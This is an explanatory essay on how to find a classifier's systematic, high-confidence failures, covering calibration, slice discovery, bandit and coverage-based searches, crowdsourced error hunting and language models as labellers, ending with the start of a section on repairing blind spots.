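# Why Look for a Classifier's Systematic Failures: Debugging, Adversarial Attack and Defence, and Human-Machine Systems

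## What is a systematic failure, and why does ordinary testing miss it?

A classifier is a trained model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts email into spam and everything else, and a radiology classifier sorts chest X-rays by whether they show an enlarged heart. Developers train a classifier on some of their labelled examples and test it on the rest. The share of these it classifies correctly is its accuracy, which is usually the figure people look at when they decide whether to use it.

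But accuracy is an average, so a classifier can do well overall and still be wrong about nearly every member of a particular group of inputs. It often gives those wrong answers high confidence scores, so nobody has a reason to check them.

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with cats and dogs. Suppose all the dogs in the training photographs are black and all the cats are white or brown. Whiskers and nose shape would separate the two animals, but colour also separates them perfectly, and the classifier may learn to use only colour. If so, it will repeatedly label white dogs as cats, with high confidence.

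### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the score between 0 and 1 that a classifier attaches to its answer. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a classifier is well calibrated, nine in ten of the answers it gives at confidence 0.9 should be correct. Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. A classifier is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy.

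Researchers group a classifier's errors by the confidence of the prediction. A known unknown is an input the classifier gets wrong with low confidence, and an unknown unknown is one it gets wrong with high confidence. There is no fixed threshold for high confidence. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, let the user set it, while Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026), in *FALCON-Discover*, use 0.90 in their main experiments.

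Even a perfectly calibrated classifier produces unknown unknowns, or errors made with high confidence. If it gives a million answers at confidence 0.95, about 50,000 of them should be wrong, so a confident error alone doesn't show that the classifier is faulty. But 0.95 is accurate for each kind of input only if the errors are spread evenly across all kinds of input. If they all fall on white dogs, 0.95 is far too high for white dogs and slightly too low for everything else, yet the average calibration still looks fine.

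Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) formalise this in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*. They measure the expected difference between the outcome (1 or 0) and the classifier's confidence at each input x, rather than how often answers at a given confidence are right. A negative difference means the classifier is overconfident at x, and a positive one means it is underconfident. These errors can cancel when averaged. If half the inputs at confidence 0.8 come out right 95% of the time and the other half 65%, the overall accuracy is exactly 80%. In artificial data with one overconfident cluster, one underconfident cluster and one well-calibrated cluster, the usual calibration plot looked nearly perfect. They also examined twelve language models on four benchmarks and found such hidden regions in many of the model-benchmark pairs, though some models were off by much the same amount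 everywhere.

Cenacchi and colleagues report a similar unevenness in confident errors on seven tabular datasets. In some, a small, findable part of the data contained a disproportionate share of these errors, while others had too few to tell whether they were concentrated.

### What counts as systematic

A slice is a group of inputs that share a describable property, such as photographs of white dogs. A systematic failure is an error rate on one slice well above the classifier's overall error rate. A blind spot is a systematic failure in which the classifier makes its errors with high confidence. The literature uses these terms more loosely. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) treats "systematic failures", "blind spots" and "unknown unknowns" as interchangeable. The differences matter in practice because a single confident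 error is an unknown unknown, but it may be a fluke. Cabrera and colleagues point out that a developer looking for patterns has to sort through thousands of errors, many of them one-offs.

Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, give a test that separates the two:

e(class y, with the attribute) ≫ e(class y, without the attribute)

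Here e is the error rate, which must be much higher on white dogs than on other dogs. The formula has no minimum gap, but in their simulations Liu and colleagues required a difference in accuracy of at least ten percentage points.

Groups are compared only within a class because a group's overall accuracy also depends on its mix of classes. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a classifier to spot enlarged hearts and tested it on 22,281 X-rays. Its overall accuracy was 0.87, but it was right about 94% of the images without an enlarged heart and only 47% of those with one. At those rates, its accuracy would be 0.89 on a group of patices in which 10% have the condition and 0.66 on a group in which 60% have it. The second group would look like a failure slice only because more of its patients have the condition,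 even though the classifier has the same accuracy on each class in both groups.

Bissoto and colleagues then used a clustering algorithm to divide the test images into 15 groups. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across these groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups based on the records (sex, age, race, X-ray angle and so on). Differences in how many patients were ill explained only part of the spread. In the worst group, the classifier labelled almost every heart "enlarged", so it was right about 98% of the enlarged hearts but only 2% of the others.

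Another group, whose members tended to be men with a high body-mass index, is arguably more worrying. The classifier's accuracy on this group was 0.89, slightly above its overall accuracy, but it caught only about one in ten enlarged hearts (a rough estimate, with a margin of 0.10 either way). Comparing accuracies would have missed this failure, which the within-class comparison detects.

### Where the failures come from

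The white dog is a case of biased training data, which lacked a combination that exists in the world. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain that neural networks are prone to this because of simplicity bias, the tendency of training to settle on the cue that is easiest to fit when several predict the label. In real cases they list from earlier work, one classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture, another recognised wolves by the snow behind them, and a pneumonia classifier relied on X-ray markers that differed between hospitals, which also had different rates of pneumonia.

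A classifier can also fail on a slice that is present in its training data, because the slice is rare or its labels are wrong. Liu and colleagues produced both kinds of failure to test their auditing tool. They made one slice rare by cutting side views down to 2% of the training images with an enlarged heart, and mislabelled another by flipping 30% of the labels on frontal images that showed an abnormality.

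Systematic failures can also arise when the training data were fine but the world has since changed. Lakkaraju and colleagues mention differences of time and place between training and use, and subtle shifts in what the task means. Bansal and Weld had in mind a commercial case in which companies offer ready-made classifiers over the web and customers apply them to data that probably differ from the provider's training data.

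Bansal and Weld also note that a model can fail systematically because it is too simple for the task, which better data won't fix. For example, a film-review classifier that only counts words will give "not bad, but good" and "not good, but bad" the same score, however many reviews it is trained on, because they contain the same words.

### Why the usual test doesn't show them

Most of these causes affect the test data as much as the training data, and mistakes on a kind of example missing from the test data cannot lower the score. If a developer sets aside a random tenth of the cat and dog photographs, that tenth contains no white dogs either, and a classifier that goes by colour alone scores 100%. Delzer and Bender say more generally that test data often have the same accidental correlations as the training data, so scores stay high until the classifier is used in a new environment. Aroyo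 and Paritosh (2021), in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, add that many evaluation sets consist largely of easy items, such as photographs with an obvious subject.

A small slice can go unnoticed even when the test includes it. A classifier with 99% accuracy could be wrong on every image in a slice that makes up 1% of the test set. Cabrera and colleagues trained a classifier to detect eyeglasses in photographs of faces with an accuracy above 99%, yet developers who studied people's descriptions of its mistakes found consistent patterns in them.

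The arithmetic gets much worse when classes are rare. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a firm that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. A bank eventually hears about a fraudulent card payment from the customer, but the firm may never find out that its classifier passed a hateful page as harmless. It has to pay someone to read pages and supply the true labels. Researchers call this person the oracle.

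Say that 0.1% of pages contain hate speech and that the classifier is right 95% of the time on each class. (Attenberg and colleagues print "95% error rate" here, but their figures only work if 95% is the accuracy.) In a random sample of 20,000 pages, the reader can expect this:

| | Classifier answers "hate speech" | Classifier answers "harmless" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful pages | 19 | 1 | 20 |
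| Harmless pages | 999 | 18,981 | 19,980 |

So a reader has to check about 20,000 pages to find one miss, and sees about 1,000 false alarms along the way. Reading only the pages that the classifier passed as harmless removes the false alarms but still leaves nearly 19,000 pages to read for each miss. The firm can't ignore these misses, even though they are rare, because a filter that handles a billion pages lets through about 50,000 hateful ones.

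Suppose that 1% of hate speech is of a kind the developers never thought of (Attenberg and colleagues mention two real examples, hatred of dwarves and hatred of data miners), and that the classifier misses all of it. This blind spot lowers accuracy on hateful pages by one percentage point. Someone checking pages at random would find one such page in every 100,000, and would need to find several to see what they had in common.

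Having the oracle check only low-confidence predictions reduces its work but misses unknown unknowns, the errors a classifier makes with high confidence. Much of active learning, the study of which examples are most worth labelling, works this way. It finds many errors, but they are known unknowns. Attenberg and colleagues write that, for finding unknown unknowns, these strategies look "exactly where we don't want to look". The classifier gives the white dog a high confidence score, so the oracle never sees it.

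In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) measured how far real classifiers behave like the one in the white-dog story. They trained image classifiers on broad categories, using only some kinds of each, and tested them on the kinds they had withheld. Accuracy fell by 29 to 40 percentage points on three of the four benchmarks, and by 7 to 13 on the fourth, a large collection of species photographs. Confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points across all four. On the largest benchmark, one widely used network's accuracy fell from 91% to 61%, while its average confidence fell from 93% to 82%.

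Confidence fell further on damaged images. When Su and colleagues degraded familiar pictures until the same network lost as much accuracy as it had on the unfamiliar kinds, its confidence dropped by 17 points on average, compared with 10 for the unfamiliar kinds. They also tested a rule that a firm might adopt, which flags low-confidence inputs for review. With the cut-off set to flag 5% of familiar inputs, the rule caught 12 to 16% of the unfamiliar ones on the larger benchmarks and 6% on the species photographs.

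These classifiers started from random weights, whereas many developers today start from a network that someone else has already trained on a large collection. That seems to help. In the one such comparison Su and colleagues ran, it cut the extra calibration error on unfamiliar kinds from 19 points to 13. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that recent image models are, if anything, underconfident on familiar data, although overconfidence in neural networks had been well established since 2017. But unfamiliar data still raised confidence relative to accuracy in every type of network they tested. Adjusting the scores after training worked well on familiar data, but under severe shifts it sometimes made calibration worse. The figures from Su and colleagues are therefore probably worse than is typical today, but the direction of the effect is hard to dispute.

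### Reasons for looking

Because blind spots take so much effort to find, there should be a good reason to look for them. Attenberg and colleagues gave three. An owner who knows a model's imperfections can improve the model where possible, prepare to deal with the remaining errors, and in some cases hedge the risk. The advertising firm might prepare by having someone on call to pull an advertisement within minutes, and hedge with a contract clause about who pays for an error.

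In 2018, Bansal and Weld gave a longer list of reasons to look for a classifier's systematic failures. The first is to understand the classifier's limitations, which matters most to a customer who has bought access to somebody else's classifier and can't retrain it. The others are to debug the classifier, attack it, prevent attacks on it, and deploy it in a hybrid human-machine system.

Debugging means tracing a failure to its cause in the data or the model and removing that cause. An attack means giving the classifier inputs that it gets wrong, in order to profit from the error. Attackers may find such inputs or make them by altering an input in a way that would not change a person's judgement of it. Defence means finding these weaknesses before an attacker does and fixing or guarding against them. In hybrid deployment, a classifier and people share the decisions, and the classifier passes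 some cases to a person, which is called deferral.

The two lists differ slightly. Attenberg and colleagues put improving the classifier first, whereas Bansal and Weld remark that anyone who only wants a more accurate classifier is probably better served by active learning, even though it passes over confident errors. They also observe that the value of a discovered error depends on what the finder plans to do with it. An attacker can stop at the first error that works reliably, but someone who wants to know the classifier's limits needs examples from every blind spot, including those nobody has thought of yet, and has to query the oracle for each label.

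## How are confident errors found with few labels?

Checking inputs at random uses almost all the labels on correct answers, and checking the least confident answers finds low-confidence errors instead of confident ones. A better search requires some idea of where the confident errors are. People can help by guessing what the developers overlooked. Errors already found can also guide the search, since a blind spot usually contains more than one.

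### Paying people to beat the classifier

Attenberg and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to submit web pages they expected a hate-speech classifier to get wrong. Workers earned one cent for every five pages, plus up to 50 cents for each page that trusted reviewers decided had fooled the classifier.

It took several attempts to get the task right. In the first version, workers waited from a few minutes to a few hours to learn whether a page had counted, so they couldn't tell if they were doing well. The next version showed workers the classifier's answer at once. But they found it much easier to look for harmless pages that the classifier called hateful than for hateful pages that it missed, which were the firm's main concern. Some also cheated by submitting random pages and claiming that the classifier was wrong about them.

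The researchers therefore split the task in two, one for each kind of error, so they could quickly reject pages of the wrong kind. They also tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence. A hateful page that the classifier labelled harmless with nearly 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and one that it labelled harmless with 75% confidence earned proportionally less. With a flat bonus, workers have no reason to look beyond the errors that are easiest to find, which tend to be borderline cases.

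For comparison, reviewers ran the firm's usual quality check on a stratified sample, with equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence. For hate speech, they found errors in 9% of the pages, while 27% of the workers' submissions were errors. For a second classifier, for adult content, the figures were 16% and just over 25%. The errors that workers found were also more serious. In a quarter of them, the classifier had labelled the page harmless with 100% confidence, whereas most errors in the stratified sample were near misses.

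These percentages don't measure quite the same thing. Workers saw the classifier's answer before deciding whether to submit a page, so the 27% leaves out pages that they tried and dropped. The percentages do show how many pages a reviewer has to label per error, which fell from about eleven to about four for hate speech, but they don't include the time workers spent searching.

Attenberg and colleagues also checked whether the workers had found patterns or just isolated errors. Using only the workers' finds, they trained a new model to separate the hateful pages that the classifier had missed from the harmless ones that it had flagged, and tested it on finds that they had held back. If the errors had nothing in common, this training would not help. The new model did well, and better than one trained in the same way on pages from the stratified sample. Each model did poorly on the other's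 pages, which suggests that the two methods find different kinds of error.

This is decent evidence that the errors were systematic, though some of the coherence may come from the workers, since someone paid for one page will probably look for more like it. The test also can't measure how many of the classifier's blind spots nobody thought of.

The idea has since worked on a larger scale. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 public challenge to find photographs that leading image classifiers got wrong. The organisers received 13,000 submissions and used them to compile a list of failure modes and a new test set.

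### Betting on groups of inputs

In the search that Lakkaraju and colleagues designed, people only supply labels, and an algorithm decides which inputs they should look at. The user first picks a critical class, meaning one that is costly to assign wrongly. The algorithm then searches the inputs that the classifier put in that class with confidence above a threshold, which was 0.65 in the experiments. It needs no access to the training data or to the inner workings of the classifier. Each query to the oracle earns a utility:

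utility = (1 for a confident error, otherwise 0) − γ × cost of the label

The labelling cost runs from 0 to 1 and is weighted by γ. In the experiments, γ was 0.2 and every image had a cost of 1, so a query scored 0.8 if it found an error and −0.2 if it didn't. For text, the cost rose with the number of words the oracle had to read.

The algorithm first partitions the inputs into groups with similar features and similar confidence, and gives each group a short description. The reasoning is that if two inputs look alike and get the same answer with similar confidence, the classifier probably handled them the same way, so if one answer is wrong, the other probably is too.

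The algorithm then has to decide which group to draw from next. This is a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler has to divide a limited number of coins between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might be better. Here the groups are the machines and the queries are the coins. The algorithm first queries one input from each group. After that, it always picks the group with the highest sum of its average utility so far and a bonus that is larger for groups with few queries.

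Unlike a slot machine, a group runs out. Every query removes an input, which changes the share of errors among those that remain, so old results become a worse guide as the group empties. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore weight each past result by this fraction:

inputs left in the group now / inputs left when the result came in

A result observed when the group had 40 inputs left counts half as much once the group has 20 left. If nobody has queried the group since, the result keeps its full weight. A standard discounted bandit instead discounts results by age, even for groups that haven't changed, and the user has to choose the discount rate.

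The method assumes that confident errors cluster in certain regions rather than turning up at random, and that the search can distinguish those regions using the features available to it. White dogs satisfy both assumptions if the search can use colour. If it can't, white and black dogs end up in the same groups, and Lakkaraju and colleagues accept that no algorithm would do better than blind search.

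They tested the method on two sets of film-related sentences, a set of Amazon reviews, and photographs of cats and dogs. To check whether the errors were concentrated in a few groups, they measured entropy, which is higher the more evenly the errors are spread. For example, errors spread evenly over eight groups have an entropy of 3 bits, while errors spread evenly over four have 2 bits, a third less. The measured entropy was 32 to 37% lower than in random groups of the same sizes, so the errors were noticeably concentrated but far from all in one group.

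The researchers scored the bandit by its regret, which is how far its total utility falls short of what it would get by always drawing from the best group. It had the lowest regret on three of the four datasets, while a standard discounted bandit did slightly better on the fourth, the Amazon reviews. On the photographs, the whole method beat random querying, querying the least confident answers, and two methods that look for inputs unlike the training data, even though those two had access to the training data. The bandit drew heavily from a group of white chihuahuas until none were left, and rarely from a group of white cats, which the classifier had seen in training.

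"Few labels" is relative, since the budget was 20% of the inputs searched. A firm with 10,000 confident answers to check would need to pay for 2,000 labels. In three of the four datasets, the researchers created the blind spots themselves by removing subgroups from the training data, which favours a method that assumes errors cluster. The Amazon reviews are a fairer test because the classifier learned from reviews of electronics and then classified reviews of books. Its errors were about as concentrated as those in the other datasets.

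A search through a fixed pool of inputs can't find a kind of error that the pool doesn't contain. Vandenhof and Law (2019), in *Contradict the Machine*, addressed this by combining the bandit with paid workers. They first derived simple rules that approximate the classifier's confident answers, for instance that a film review containing "best" but not "bad" is positive. A worker then received a review that fitted the rule. If the review was negative, the worker had found a confident error. If it was positive, the worker tried to rewrite it as a negative review that still fitted the rule.

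On three text datasets, this method achieved 32 to 69% more utility than the bandit of Lakkaraju and colleagues. Picking the rules at random worked about as well as picking them with a bandit, so the gain seems to come from the workers and the rules. On the film reviews, where the rules matched the classifier poorly, workers did about as well without them. It's also unclear how often reviews like the rewritten ones would appear in practice.

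### Counting errors or covering them

Bansal and Weld objected to the goal of the bandit search. If every error earns the same reward, the tenth near-identical error counts as much as the first from an unknown blind spot. The best policy is then to find the group with the most errors and keep searching it. When they ran such a policy on a classifier trained without images of black cats, most of the first five errors it found were mackerel tabbies photographed near a cage.

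They objected that five errors clustered in one part of a blind spot count as much as five that show its full extent, and that an error on a very unusual input counts as much as one on a common kind of input.

Their alternative is to reward coverage. An error tells the user something about the inputs that resemble it, so they score a set of errors by how much of the whole pool it tells the user about:

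coverage = sum over all inputs of (confidence in the input × its similarity to the nearest error found)

Here "nearest" means most similar, and similarity falls from 1 towards 0 as distance increases. Suppose the pool has two groups, one of 100 inputs and one of 60. The classifier's confidence is 0.9 on every input, and similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups. Seven errors in the first group score 100 × 0.9 = 90. Six errors there and one in the second score 160 × 0.9 = 144, whereas a simple count of errors would score both sets 7.

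Finding the set of queries with the best coverage is computationally intractable, even for someone who already knows where every error is. But each further error in the same region adds less than the one before, and for scores of this kind a greedy search, which always takes whatever adds most, comes within a constant factor of the best possible result. That guarantee only holds if the search has the locations of the errors. A real search doesn't, so Bansal and Weld multiply the gain from each input by the estimated probability that it is an error. The estimate starts from the classifier's own confidence, and the search revises it for a whole cluster of inputs at a time:

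new estimate = (λ × starting estimate + errors found in the cluster) / (λ + queries made in the cluster)

The larger λ is, the more evidence it takes to shift the estimate. With λ at 10 and a starting estimate of 0.1, five errors in ten queries raise the estimate to (1 + 5) / 20 = 0.3.

Bansal and Weld compared this search with the bandit on their own versions of the same four datasets. The search achieved 24% more coverage on one set of sentences and 42 to 46% more on the other three datasets. On average, it reached 60.9% of an upper bound, the coverage of a greedy search that knows where all the errors are, ranging from 48% on the photographs to 74% on the Amazon reviews.

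The comparison with the bandit is a little unfair because the bandit wasn't built to maximise coverage. A more serious problem is that a much simpler method, querying the least confident inputs, may do just as well. Bansal and Weld reported that their search beat this method on all four datasets. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, reran the comparison with the same data, drawing 1,000 random samples of 1,000 inputs from each dataset and allowing 100 queries. They found that the simpler method consistently achieved more coverage than Bansal and Weld's search.

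Their explanation is that the formula uses the confidence of the inputs near an error and ignores the confidence of the error itself. Low-confidence errors are easier to find, and if enough of them lie close to confident answers, the coverage score rises even though the search has found few of the confident errors it was meant to find. The two teams used samples of different sizes, which may partly explain why their results disagree, but the formula is flawed regardless of that difference.

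Later work still aimed to find varied errors but chose queries differently. In *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2023) have annotators label a batch of inputs each round. The algorithm picks each batch partly to confirm suspected patterns of error and partly to find new ones.

### How many errors should a search find anyway?

Maurer and Bennette also objected to all of the earlier searches. The earlier work set its confidence threshold at 0.65, and a well-calibrated classifier gets 35% of its answers wrong at that confidence. A search that finds errors at that rate shows only that the confidence scores are accurate. A search is interesting when it finds more errors than the scores predict.

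They proposed measuring this with the Standardized Discovery Ratio:

SDR = errors found / sum over all queried inputs of (1 − confidence)

The denominator is the number of errors expected if the confidence scores are right. Maurer and Bennette adapted the ratio from medical statistics, where the standardized mortality ratio compares the deaths in a group of patients with the number expected from their initial risks. Fifty queries at confidence 0.9 should yield 50 × 0.1 = 5 errors. If the search finds 12, the ratio is 12 / 5 = 2.4.

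With so few queries, some of the excess could be luck. If the classifier is well calibrated and its errors are independent, 50 queries at 0.9 confidence will produce five errors on average, and eight or more about one time in eight, so a ratio of 1.6 isn't very surprising. Twelve or more errors would happen only about three times in a thousand.

Maurer and Bennette also designed a search to go with the ratio. It gives a reward of log(1/(1 − confidence)) for each error, and subtracts the average distance from each input in the pool to the nearest error found. A calibrated classifier makes one error in ten answers at confidence 0.9, and one in a hundred at 0.99. Because of the logarithm, the reward for an error at 0.99 is twice the reward for one at 0.9 rather than ten times, which keeps the search from using all its queries on extremely rare errors. On the two sets of sentences, this search,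 the bandit, the coverage search and querying the least confident inputs all had similar ratios. On the photographs, the new search's median ratio was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of the other two.

The older searches look worse in a later test by the same group. In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) trained three image classifiers, each with a different fault. The first sorted cats from dogs, but its training images included no black cats. The second sorted faces by gender and was trained on colour photographs but tested on greyscale ones. The third sorted footwear and was trained for too long, so it fitted its training images too closely. The researchers corrected all three classifiers' confidence scores so that a high ratio would not just reflect poor calibration in general. They then ran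 each search 1,000 times, with 50 queries per run.

On the cats and dogs and on the footwear, the bandit, the coverage search and random querying all found errors about as often as the confidence scores predicted, giving ratios near 1. On the faces, all three found nearly twice as many errors as predicted. That classifier was overconfident almost everywhere on greyscale images, so the high ratio is little evidence that the searches worked well. A ratio is therefore only informative when compared with that of a random sample. Bennette and colleagues make a similar theoretical point, that an expected ratio above 1 proves overconfidence when the inputs are a random sample, but only suggests it when a search has picked them.

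Bennette and colleagues' own search had ratios well above 1 on the same cat and dog images, so there were errors to find. The search ranks images by how little they must be altered to change the classifier's answer.

They also checked Bansal and Weld's worry that a search will get stuck in one region with many errors, and found no sign of it. All the searches spread their queries about equally widely, including the one designed for coverage. However, spread was measured by the pixel-based distance from each image to the nearest queried image, whether or not the classifier had mislabelled that one. A search could do well on this measure and still find all its errors in one blind spot, so the result doesn't rule out a run of near-identical finds like the tabbies.

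More recently, Cenacchi and colleagues have looked for signs of overconfidence before the oracle labels anything. They blend each input with similar training examples, in proportions of 10, 20 and 30%, and record how much the classifier's score moves and how often its answer flips. They also check how typical the input is of the training data and whether its neighbours share a label. Confident answers that are easy to flip or have little support in the training data are reviewed first. On the datasets where confident errors were most concentrated, this type of ranking found many more of them than the best earlier method, while ranking by confidence alone found few. The best version of the ranking varied by dataset. The method needs the training data, which a customer who buys access to a classifier doesn't have.

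### Language models as searchers and labellers

A language model can do the searching in place of the paid workers. *AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) used one to search for the failures of an image classifier that reads handwritten digits in ten colours. The researchers removed some of the 100 combinations of digit and colour from the training data: every 7, everything in cyan, or ten combinations at random. The language model proposed a combination, a program produced the image and ran the classifier on it, and the language model used the result to choose the next one. In some runs, a statistical model of the failures so far overrode the language model's choice a tenth of the time.

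The search did much better when the missing combinations had a digit or a colour in common than when they were random. This fits the first assumption of Lakkaraju and colleagues, that a search can only learn from its finds if the errors follow a pattern. Without the override, the search finished faster but could miss failures unrelated to those it had already found. It did significantly worse when the language model could decide when to consult the statistical model than when it was overridden at a fixed rate.

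Martin and colleagues then tried the method on a real system that detects other aircraft from the air, with 1,440 combinations of weather, season, background, cloud cover and time of day. Nobody had planted any failures this time, but the search still found some. This approach needs almost no labelling. Whoever requests a picture of a cyan 7 already knows what it shows, so no oracle is needed as long as the image generator produces what was requested. But a person still has to list the categories, and the search will miss any blind spot that depends on something outside that list.

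Studies of other kinds of system show the same tension between counting failures and covering their variety. In *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025), researchers asked GPT-4o for 10,000 situations in which an autonomous agent would probably fail. These situations exposed many failures, but a purpose-built testing tool balanced number and variety better. Researchers who test language models also disagree about the goal. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (2025) describes a search for the passages that produce the highest error rate within a budget, which is close to counting, while the goal in *ProbeLLM* (2026) is to find as many different recurring failure modes as possible, which is closer to coverage.

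Language models can also do some of the labelling. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) compares several models' labels with the consensus of human annotators on 100 cases. The models were wrong on 4 to 10% of the 79 cases that people found clear, and on 24 to 48% of the 21 that people were unsure about. These samples are small, so the error rates are only a rough guide.

Even a labeller with a 5% error rate produces many false alarms when the errors being sought are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 confident answers are wrong, and the labeller is right 95% of the time on both wrong and correct answers. It will flag about 48 of the real errors and about 48 correct answers, so half of its flags are false. A person then needs to check around 95 answers, which is still far fewer than 1,000. The bigger danger is that the language model makes the same mistakes as the classifier, because it will then mark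 those wrong answers as correct and nobody will check them.

Another option is to use the language model only to decide what people should label. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) uses a model's predicted labels to choose which inputs to send to the oracle. The predicting model can be smaller than the model under test, which reduces computation. But the method aims to estimate overall performance from few labels, and that estimate can be accurate even when a blind spot goes undetected.

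People can also save labels after finding the first errors, when they want to know which other inputs belong to the same slice. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) studied online comments labelled for toxicity. They used a language model's internal representation of each comment and asked an annotator only about those whose slice membership was most uncertain. For comments that readers disagreed with, 250 labels out of 12,504 were enough to get membership right 86% of the time. Querying uncertain cases makes sense here because the uncertainty is about slice membership, not the classifier's answer.

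A few hundred labels were enough for the slices of comments about women or Christians, which tend to share vocabulary. For slices based on readers' reactions, simpler methods' results barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels. People had defined all of these slices in advance, so the experiment tested how few labels someone needs to trace a pattern they already suspect, which is easier than discovering one.

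### The right objective depends on the use

Bansal and Weld point out that the value of an error depends on what it will be used for. They worked out an objective only for a customer who wants to know the limits of somebody else's classifier, so any conclusions about the other uses are inference.

A developer who is debugging also wants coverage, because nobody will fix a blind spot that the search misses. But coverage as Bansal and Weld define it increases little when the search finds a second error close to the first, and a developer usually needs several nearby errors to identify the cause. A developer can't tell from one misclassified white dog whether the problem is the colour, the breed or the sofa behind it.

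The bandit tends to return to the same spot, which helps an attacker, who needs only one error that is easy to find and works repeatedly. The Standardized Discovery Ratio doesn't matter much to an attacker, because an error that could be predicted from the confidence scores is just as useful, provided the system acts on it.

Defenders have to consider the worst case. Coverage gives more weight to regions with many ordinary inputs, but an attacker can choose inputs from a region that ordinary users never reach. If the invented pool above had a third group of just two inputs, finding an error there would add at most 1.8 to a coverage score of 144, yet those two inputs might be all an attacker needs. A defender would rather judge a search by the most damaging error it missed. Nobody can observe that error directly, so the defender has to estimate its severity from how hard a capable searcher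 tried to find damaging errors and failed.

In a hybrid system, an error matters if a person would have avoided it. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 30% of one slice and people on 35%, while on a second slice the classifier is wrong on 10% and people on 2%. Handing people 100 cases from the first slice would add five errors, and handing them 100 from the second would remove eight, yet coverage and error counts would both draw attention to the first. To find slices like the second, the search has to record how often people get each kind of input wrong, so the oracle can't simply be the people whose error rates are being measured.

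## Does finding a blind spot help to repair the classifier?

A developer who has found a few dozen confident errors still doesn't know what to change. To repair the classifier, they have to group the errors into a slice, work out what its members share, form a hypothesis about the cause, change the data or the training, and test the result on fresh data. A mistake in an early step can make all the later work useless.

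A well-known medical case shows what each step involves. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, in which air has leaked into the space around the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the air out. In 2020, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described a pneumothorax classifier that relied on these drains and did much worse on X-rays of collapsed lungs with no drain. Those X-rays tend to come from untreated patients, so the classifier was least reliable for the people who needed it most. The label "pneumothorax" covers treated and untreated patients without distinguishing them, a problem the researchers called hidden stratification.

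Suppose a test set has 1,000 X-rays of pneumothorax, 900 with a drain and 100 without (these numbers are invented). If the classifier finds 95% of those with a drain and 50% of those without, it finds 855 + 50 = 905, or 90.5%, which looks good. Of the 95 it misses, 50 have no drain and 45 do. If nobody recorded which images show a drain, the developer needs another way to tell the two groups apart.

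### Grouping the errors

Slice discovery methods try to do this automatically. Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues published in 2022, is still a common point of comparison. It starts with CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, which turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar images get similar embeddings, and a caption's embedding lies close to that of the picture it describes. Domino then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as several overlapping clouds of points, one per slice. The fit maximises this quantity:

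sum over inputs of log [ sum over slices of P(slice) × P(embedding | slice) × (P(true label | slice) × P(classifier's answer | slice))^γ ]

Without the part raised to the power γ, this would be ordinary clustering by appearance, and the missed X-rays might end up scattered among clusters of large patients, small patients and tilted pictures. That part favours slices whose members share both a true label and a classifier's answer, such as a label of "pneumothorax" and an answer of "healthy". The larger γ is, the more strongly the method groups images by type of error. If γ is too large, the method puts all 95 misses together, whether or not they show a drain. Domino then looks for phrases whose embeddings lie close to each slice.

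Liu and colleagues extended Domino to medical data by adding the radiologist's report and the technical record of each X-ray to the embedding. One fault they planted resembles the chest-drain case in reverse. In the training images for a pneumothorax classifier, tubes and other devices mostly appeared in patients without a pneumothorax (a correlation of 0.7), so the classifier should miss collapsed lungs when a device is visible. The other two faults were the rare side views and the flipped labels described earlier.

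They scored the results by Precision@10, the share of images from the planted slice among the ten that most clearly belong to a discovered slice. The bottom row shows the same share among all errors, without grouping.

| Data used to group the images | Devices | Rare side views | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and technical record | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
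| Report and technical record | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Technical record only | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Image, report and technical record | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| No grouping | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

For the devices, the best version gets about six images in ten right, a fairly small gain over the nearly five in ten for a developer who just looks through the errors. The gain is much larger for the side views, but the technical record includes the angle of each X-ray, which is almost enough to identify them. Adding data sources didn't reliably help, since the version with all three was never the best.

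These scores are also somewhat optimistic. Liu and colleagues let the method return up to five slices and reported the one with the highest score, which a developer who doesn't already know the faulty slice can't do. They also took a fifth of the test images from the slice with the planted fault.

### From a slice to a cause

To describe a slice, Liu and colleagues compared the words in its reports and records with those for correctly classified images of the same class. Words that were more common in the failing slice got a high score. For the device fault, words such as "tube" and "line" scored highest, as a developer would hope.

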